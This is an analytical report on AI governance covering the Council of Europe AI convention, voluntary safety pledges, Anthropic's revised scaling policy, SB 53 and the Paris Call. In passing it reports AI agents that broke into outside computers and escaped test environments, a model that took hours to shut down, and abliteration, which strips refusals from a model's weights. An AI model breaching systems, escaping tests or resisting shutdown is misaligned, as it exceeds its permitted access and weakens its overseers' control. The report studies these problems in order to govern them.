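The convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act's exemption for testing has no such general exception, which is one reason lawyers disagree about the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The convention would be clearer than the Act if a test exposed private messages or medical records, but the duty to act would belong to a government that had joined the convention, not to the developer.

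### Who has joined

Twenty states and the EU had signed the convention by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, which is how a signatory agrees to be bound.

| | Signed | Ratified | Declared approach to private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | September 2024 | May 2026 | Applies the treaty's obligations through the AI Act |
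| UK | September 2024 | No | None recorded |
| US | September 2024 | No | None recorded |
| Norway | September 2024 | No | Will apply the treaty's obligations |
| Canada and Japan | February 2025 | No | None recorded |
| Ukraine | May 2025 | No | Will take other appropriate measures |

The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty after signing it. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The member governments approved the treaty in April through the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May. No EU country has signed separately, but under EU law, agreements the EU concludes also bind its members.

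The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Once both requirements are met, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the four remaining ratifications all arrived on 15 December 2026, including at least three from member states, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

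The UK and the US have signed the convention but not ratified it, so they have no duty yet to carry it out. International law requires them only to avoid defeating its purpose. The lack of US ratification matters most because many of the leading developers are there. China, home to most of the others, did not take part in the negotiations. It could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree. Any party can leave with slightly more than three months' notice.

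### Remedies, oversight and reports

The convention leaves most enforcement to institutions inside each country. Under Article 14, parties must provide accessible and effective remedies when AI violates human rights, to the extent that their other international obligations require it. If a system could significantly affect people's rights, those people must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and to complain to an authority. For example, a person rejected by hiring software would need to know what part the software played.

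Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This can be an existing body, such as a data protection authority. The explanatory report also allows a body inside a government department, if it is sufficiently distant from the officials it oversees. The strength of the oversight will depend on the powers and staff that each government provides.

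Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states and organisations that have joined. The Conference can discuss problems, hold public hearings and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, although parties should consider them in good faith. The Conference has no inspectors, whereas the Council of Europe's 1987 convention against torture set up a committee that visits prisons and police stations.

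The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the Council's basic principles. It has no equivalent power over a state that only breaks the AI convention.

### Which courts could hear a case

No international court has automatic jurisdiction under the AI convention. If two parties disagree about its meaning or application, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They could agree to go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. Some states have already accepted that court's jurisdiction, so a dispute between two of them might go there without a new agreement, depending on the conditions each attached to its acceptance.

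The European Court of Human Rights cannot rule that a state has broken the AI convention, but it can rule that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges governments to protect people against some dangers that others create. In 2004 the Court found that Turkey had violated the right to life in a case about a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Court said that the duty to protect life covers dangerous activities whether or not a public body runs them, so a state's duty could extend to the activities of a private AI developer.

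The AI convention could also influence such a case indirectly. The Court takes account of other treaties when it interprets human rights, and held in 2008 that the state concerned need not have ratified all of them. The judges might therefore treat risk assessment and testing as part of the protection a government should provide. They have not yet had to decide this, and a vague treaty would give them limited help in setting a standard.

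### What states may do about a breach

General international law gives states some remedies that the convention does not mention. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows them to respond to a "material breach", meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. These rights do not apply to provisions protecting people in treaties "of a humanitarian character", which many lawyers take to include human rights treaties.

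States can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed in response to another state's breach. One example is withholding a benefit promised in a trade agreement. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures must aim to restore compliance, be proportionate and leave fundamental human rights unaffected. The injured state must normally first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. Lawyers disagree about whether states not injured by the breach may also take countermeasures.

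Governments seldom use these remedies over rights treaties. Under a trade treaty, a state can answer a new tariff with one of its own. But if one country tolerated discriminatory hiring software, another would gain nothing by withdrawing protection from its own workers. Trade retaliation would hurt the second country's firms to benefit people who cannot vote there, and might draw criticism of its government's own record. Governments could reason differently about a dangerous AI model, because it can harm people abroad and so give their government a direct interest in responding.

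### An example with a British company

Suppose that the convention is in force for the UK and Norway, and that the UK relies on companies' voluntary promises. A London developer releases an AI agent that breaks into hospitals in both countries and publishes patient records. British officials had received a warning but did nothing. (All of this is invented.)

A British patient could complain to the UK's designated authority and perhaps sue the developer under data protection law. She could not sue under the AI convention, because a treaty creates rights in British courts only if Parliament puts them into law. But the Human Rights Act 1998 lets her rely on the European Convention on Human Rights against a British public authority.

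If the British patient lost in the domestic courts, she would have four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In 2008 the Court found that Finland had violated a nurse's right to private life because a public hospital had not protected her medical records from unauthorised access. The patient's case would be harder because it would concern a failure to regulate a private company. She would need to show that officials should have acted and that reasonable measures were available. Even if she won compensation, the Court could not order the developer to withdraw its model.

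Norway could negotiate with the UK or raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, but it could not call a meeting on its own. It would first have to explain why relying on promises broke the treaty when the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures. Norway's best argument would be that the UK failed to act on a warning. Norway could also bring a case in Strasbourg under the European Convention on Human Rights. Its case would be stronger for patients in Britain than for those in Norway, because a state's duties generally extend only to people within its jurisdiction. Norway could respond more quickly by restricting the company's products in Norway under its own law.

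Neither the AI convention as it stands nor the Strasbourg court would help if the developer and its government were American, because the US has not ratified the convention and does not belong to the court's human rights system.

### How a treaty can work without penalties

Defenders of rights treaties argue that these treaties work mainly by changing domestic law. A government that intends to ratify has to compare its laws with the treaty, as North Macedonia plans to do. After ratification, campaigners can cite the state's promises, and judges in many countries prefer to interpret unclear laws in line with treaty obligations. The convention may change little in the EU, because the AI Act already exists, but it could have a larger effect in a country that has no AI law.

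Peer review is the other argument in the convention's defence. Officials who must explain their record to colleagues from other countries may correct a weakness to avoid embarrassment, or learn how another country dealt with it. But each government writes its own report, and the process is slow. Even if the convention took effect in April 2027, the first reports would not be due until April 2029.

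Research on older rights treaties gives this defence mixed support. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that countries that had ratified such treaties did not reliably treat people better, and some appeared to treat them worse. The political scientist Beth Simmons reported more encouraging results in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people had both a reason and some means to demand their rights.

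Simmons's explanation depends on people knowing they have a grievance. Someone rejected by hiring software may know enough to complain, but nobody outside a laboratory may know that a dangerous model has escaped its test environment. The convention is therefore likely to do more about discrimination than about the gravest risks from advanced models. Nuclear inspectors do not have to wait for a victim to complain. The European Parliament has called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

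## Company pledges made in Seoul and at the White House

The Council of Europe's convention lets governments count companies' voluntary promises towards their own duties under it, so it matters whether companies keep those promises. Leading AI developers made safety promises to governments at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. None of these promises carries a penalty if broken. The largest American developers can show that they have done much of what they promised in 2023, but outsiders cannot check the rest. In February 2026 one of these companies, Anthropic, dropped the most demanding promise in its own safety policy.

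### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at the summit that South Korea and the UK held in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.) Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu among the signatories. By February 2025 the total had reached 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

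*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. It agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

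That last promise is strict, but each company sets its own thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice.

The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a company commits to a particular response if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Microsoft's framework, for example, allows release at low or medium risk and requires further review and safeguards at high or critical risk.

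Four companies had published a framework by September 2024 and 13 others had promised one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework. The commitments set no consequence for missing the deadline. Two of the eight, IBM and Mistral AI, have also signed the EU's Code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk.

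### What the compliance studies measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on the earlier White House commitments. Fifteen companies made these commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The eight commitments included external testing, protecting model weights against theft and reporting what models can and cannot do.

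The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no checks, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had passed each check. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 checks), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60 percent.

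The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent. Each of the 16 companies faced three checks on this, so together they passed about eight of 48. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI passed any.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise about weights barely applied to them. The first version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a low-scoring company could argue that its models weren't covered.

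The method could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, so a company could pass a check with a misleading description. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company earned the same point for a test it would have run anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them, and recommend that companies report what they have done, for example six months after signing.

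*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Its 65 weighted criteria are based partly on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers concede that this may be natural in such a young field. They work for SaferAI, which also campaigns for stricter enforcement.

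They also found the promises so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them, which matters more for enforcement. A low score shows only that a company's framework is weak on paper, and the company may still be careful in practice.

An outside reviewer with access to internal records could find out what a company actually does. Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, have promised to commission such reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's review covers only whether it followed its main procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right executives approved a release without judging whether the approval was justified.

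Anthropic has also reported some breaches of its own. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, so it might have underestimated its models. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The disclosure was candid, but Anthropic had written the rule itself, and it found and assessed its own breach before relaxing the rule.

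### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last. If a model became capable enough to need the next level and the protections were not ready, the company would stop and build them first.

Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The quotations below come from version 2.2 (2025) and its replacement, version 3.0 (2026).

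| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections are not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | No general promise to pause, but a promise to delay in two situations |
| Stronger protections for future models | Anthropic's own requirements, largely undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
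| A rival proceeds without protections | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic need not adopt the industry-wide recommendations |
| Regular public account of risks | Summaries of test results when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. The policy defines this for now as a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own is safe.

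Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and cannot show that it is safe. If its nearest rival is two years behind, Anthropic must delay. If three rivals are level with it and all can show that their models are safe, Anthropic must delay until it can do the same. But if one of the three is careless, Anthropic may go ahead. The promise therefore no longer applies in a close race with a reckless competitor, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is in one.

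Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new policy. The main one is that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also found it harder than expected to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. This was not enough to show that they were dangerous, but it meant that Anthropic could not argue they were safe. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

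Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have had to spend heavily or stop, so it had an incentive not to admit the crossing.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In a second post, thezvi describes the new policy as a plan of action with no real commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

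Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the old policy more binding than it was. In 2023 the policy's exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it covered any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

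Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

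Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but the case is still discouraging for anyone who hopes pledges can restrain developers. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, which it says it could do at reasonable cost, but it withdrew the more expensive promises before they fell due. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below an intolerable level. That promise makes no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. Anthropic could answer that Seoul let each company define an intolerable risk for itself.

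Anthropic revised the new policy four times in under five months, with the fourth revision in July 2026. Some changes strengthened it. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The same month, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was appropriate.

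The company has also met some nonbinding goals. By October, nearly three months ahead of schedule, it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic itself assessed whether it had met this goal. It also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

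According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The Future of Life Institute criticised the company at the time for racing towards AI that can build its own successors. Even if a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, the policy would require Anthropic to delay only in the two situations above.

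### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

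The accord is one page long. Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

- technical and operational controls that monitor what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
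- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

The auditor is the main improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check whether companies kept them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which reports to a committee of the company's board. If the committee ignores a bad report, no one outside the company has the authority under the accord to intervene.

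*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the measures into laws or regulations, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Meta signed the accord but had refused to sign the EU's Code on the ground that it created legal uncertainty, which shows how much legal status matters to companies.

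Most of the follow-up in the first days came from the government. An executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain how it would work. Press accounts of the accord mention no deadline for appointing an auditor and no duty to publish the findings. The public may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has set up all four layers or done nothing.

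The table shows the status, in autumn 2026, of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The information on frameworks comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve companies. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026.

| Companies | White House commitments (2023) | Published safety framework | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
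| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| G42, Magic, Naver | No | Yes | No |
| IBM, Inflection AI | Yes | No | No |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | No | No |

A "no" in the last column does not necessarily mean that a company refused, since all six companies that signed are American.

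### Law against deceptive statements

A company may become liable if its public promises mislead people. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, many of which no law had required.

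The FTC would find it easier to challenge a false statement about the present than a broken promise about the future. A developer's claim that an outside auditor had checked its controls would be false if no auditor had. If the developer promised to pause and later changed its mind, the FTC would probably have to show that the promise was misleading when the company made it. Anthropic announced its change openly and explained it, which would make such a case even harder. The FTC would also have to show that a promise about training mattered to people choosing a chatbot.

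Even a successful case may cost the company little at first. The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order.

In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an inquiry lets the agency gather evidence and does not mean that a company has broken the law. It could still show whether a developer had done what it said, because the FTC can demand internal documents.

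Under American law, investors can also sue a company over false statements of important facts in the documents for a public share sale. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to Techkoll. Courts usually reject claims based on vague ambitions, so a company that rewrites a firm promise as a goal reduces its legal risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports may increase its risk, because they describe protections that the company claims to have in place already.

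### State laws that make frameworks binding

California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework.

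SB 53 therefore makes the promises in a covered company's framework legally binding. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then releases a model without that test. The attorney general has to prove only that the company made the promise and broke it, not that the model is dangerous or that a careful company would have tested it.

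The penalty is small, however. If skipping the test saved the company $20 million, as in the earlier examples, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would still leave it $19 million better off. The attorney general would need to prove more than 20 separate violations before the fines exceeded the saving. The embarrassment of a public case probably deters companies more than the fines do.

A company can also change its framework and drop a promise, as long as it
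publishes and explains any significant change within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. This rule would also have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, since the company published the new policy and its reasons.

A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. This lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine. California's attorney general would therefore look first to the compliance framework to decide whether Anthropic had broken its promises, even if the public knew only the Responsible Scaling Policy.

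## The Paris Call and the proposed Technology Stability Board

In autumn 2026 several governments tried to turn safety promises like those made in Seoul into lasting international cooperation. In September more than twenty leaders asked UN members to explore creating a new institution for the most advanced AI, and in November six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither text sets up an inspector or penalties. Canada has also proposed a Technology Stability Board, modelled on an international body for financial regulation that has no legal power over its members but has led them to change their laws.

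### The September statement at the UN

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, while leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports slightly fewer endorsements, probably because the statement stayed open to new signatures.

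The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments once AI systems passed agreed capability thresholds.

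The first request has an odd addressee, because only a government can make a test mandatory for every developer. The third is more ambitious, but it covers only some of what enforcement needs. An institution of this kind could write precise rules and help detect breaches, but the leaders did not propose that it rule on breaches or impose sanctions, and they left the thresholds for later negotiation.

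UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement. The US government rejected global control of AI the next day. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed centralised control of AI by international bodies. The General Assembly can set up a new body without American consent, but that body could not make an American company open its laboratory.

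### What the Paris Call contains

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, many by video. The meeting followed talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

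The main promises are as follows:

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and a public collection of non-sensitive results | Which tests to run, which results are unacceptable, and when the framework will be ready |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks | Who receives the information, when, and in how much detail |
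| Incident warning | Governments, researchers and developers will share information and report incidents | Deadlines, and whether to create a new mechanism for cooperation |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control | When a developer must use them |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Who will run the channels and what legal protection they will carry |

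In the text, developers "commit" to disclose risks and to have shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. One way to remove them is abliteration, which alters a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but do not promise to pass any.

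The strictest-sounding promise is to comply with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation and oversight by those authorities. Its strength depends on the country, because it adds little to the law where a strict standard already binds developers and gives companies nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised a standard.

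The Paris Call addresses two matters that the AI Act does not clearly cover. Its shutdown promise expressly includes training and internal use, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the agents that escaped during tests in the summer. The signatories also see value in sharing "precursor signals", or signs of possible serious harm. These could include near misses that fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident.

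The published versions differ in one word. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version from Government.nl, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification. This has little practical effect, because the longer versions do not specify who would verify what, but it would be more serious in a treaty, whose parties need a single authentic text.

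### Who signed and who did not

| | Governments | Companies and other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, according to Canada | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia; four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
| Attended, but accounts differ on whether they signed | Japan, Sierra Leone, the UK | |
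| Attended without signing | The United States | |
| Did not sign, and no reported attendance | China | Google, Meta |

The Dutch government also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK as signatories. Its nine countries are France and the eight others whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's summary of the French communiqué. The Dutch foreign ministry may have mistaken attendance for signature, or the three may have signed after Canada drew up its list. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November.

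Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part for the United States, which shows that the US government was willing to discuss the subject even though it would not sign.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord of September. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but not the Paris Call. The accord already calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator, so these four would find it hard to object to outside evaluation in principle. They may have objected to something else in the Paris Call, or to signing a promise to foreign governments.

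### Two promises measured against the five parts of enforcement

The Paris Call's promises on shutdown and independent evaluation are among its most concrete, so they give it the best chance of passing the test.

| Part of enforcement | Shutdown mechanisms | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | Partly: the mechanism must exist and cover training and internal use, but need not work within a set time | No: developers will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
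| Bound party | Developers that signed, politically but not legally | The same |
| Way to detect a breach | None | None, though an evaluator knows whether it received access |
| Body that decides | None | None |
| Consequence | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation |

The developers promised only to have the means to shut systems down when things go wrong. Some press accounts overstate this commitment. BetaKit, for example, describes it as a promise to actually shut the systems down. A company that kept a dangerous model running for a week could argue that it had kept its promise, as long as it had a working way to shut the model down.

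The kill switch failure of September 2026, when engineers took more than two hours to stop a model by hand, is a harder case. If this happened to a signatory today, the company could say it had a mechanism, since its staff did stop the model. A critic could answer that a switch that didn't work when it was needed doesn't count as a fail-safe. Nobody has the authority to settle the argument, and outsiders would probably not know about the delay unless the company disclosed it.

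A signatory also could not switch off every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download, and the words "within their control" exclude those copies. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* adds that a system spread across many servers is difficult to stop, and that the signatories named no international authority able to order a suspension.

The evaluation promise contains more exceptions, because the evaluation must be appropriate, proportionate and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has always given evaluators three days with its filtered public product could say it was following existing practice. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have already accepted more, including, where appropriate, tests of a version with the fewest safeguards.

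Breaches of this promise would be easier to discover, however. An evaluator knows how long it had to test a model and which version it tested, and could publish those facts if its contract allowed. The planned public collection of results could also help, because people could see if a major model was missing. But the signatories agreed to publish only non-sensitive findings, so a developer might explain a missing entry by saying that the results were sensitive.

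### The Technology Stability Board and its model

Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board would give governments a permanent place to work on such details. It is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. Others had already suggested adapting that model to technology. Robert Fay of CIGI, a Canadian think tank, suggested a Digital Stability Board in 2019, and in 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman called for a Geotechnology Stability Board in *Foreign Affairs*.

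The G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the failure of large banks spread losses around the world. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international bodies. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, but the board can still influence the law, as shown by its rule on how the largest banks must prepare for failure.

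The members first agreed on the problem, which was that governments had used public money in 2008 to rescue banks whose failure would have damaged the whole economy. In November 2015, the board published a standard requiring the world's most important banks to hold enough capital and special debt for investors, not taxpayers, to bear the losses. The minimum was 16 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18 percent from 2022.

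Banks did not have to meet this standard until national authorities adopted it. The US Federal Reserve issued its own rule in December 2016, and the EU passed legislation in 2019. From then on, a bank that fell short was breaking US or EU law, and its usual regulator could act against it.

The board also uses peer review to check whether its members keep their promises. Officials from other countries examine how a member has carried out agreed reforms, discuss the findings with it and publish a report with recommendations. The member can ignore the recommendations, but it must explain itself to officials whose cooperation it will need in the next crisis.

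A technology board could follow the same steps. It might agree that outside evaluators should have at least 20 working days with each leading model before release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Regulators in Canada, Japan and other member countries would write this into their own rules, and a team from other countries would later check whether developers had really given that access. (The example is invented, and the board might choose a different subject altogether.)

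Turning the standard into law would be the hardest step. When the Financial Stability Board began, bank regulators could already inspect a bank, restrict its business or take away its licence. Few countries outside the EU have anyone with comparable powers over AI models. A government that joined a technology board would often have to pass a law and set up a regulator before it could adopt the standard.

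The standards would also be harder to write. Auditors know how to check a bank's capital, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A board could start with procedures, such as access for evaluators or a common form for reporting incidents, and wait until the science improves to define which test scores count as dangerous.

Even in finance, countries adopt agreed rules late. The last part of the Basel III rules on bank capital, written by a related committee of regulators, was due to start in January 2023. The EU applied most of it two years late, and the UK put it off until 2027. AI developers release new models every few months, so an AI standard delayed that long could be obsolete before it took effect.

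### How the Financial Action Task Force imposes costs

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, puts much more pressure on governments than the Financial Stability Board does. It sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing and, like the Board, does so without a treaty. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow these standards.

Teams of experts visit each country to assess its laws and how well they work. If they find serious weaknesses, the country normally has time to correct them. If it does not make enough progress, the task force can put it on a public "grey list" and agree a plan of reforms with it. Countries with the most serious failings go on a "black list", and the task force calls on its members to protect themselves against those countries, with countermeasures if necessary.

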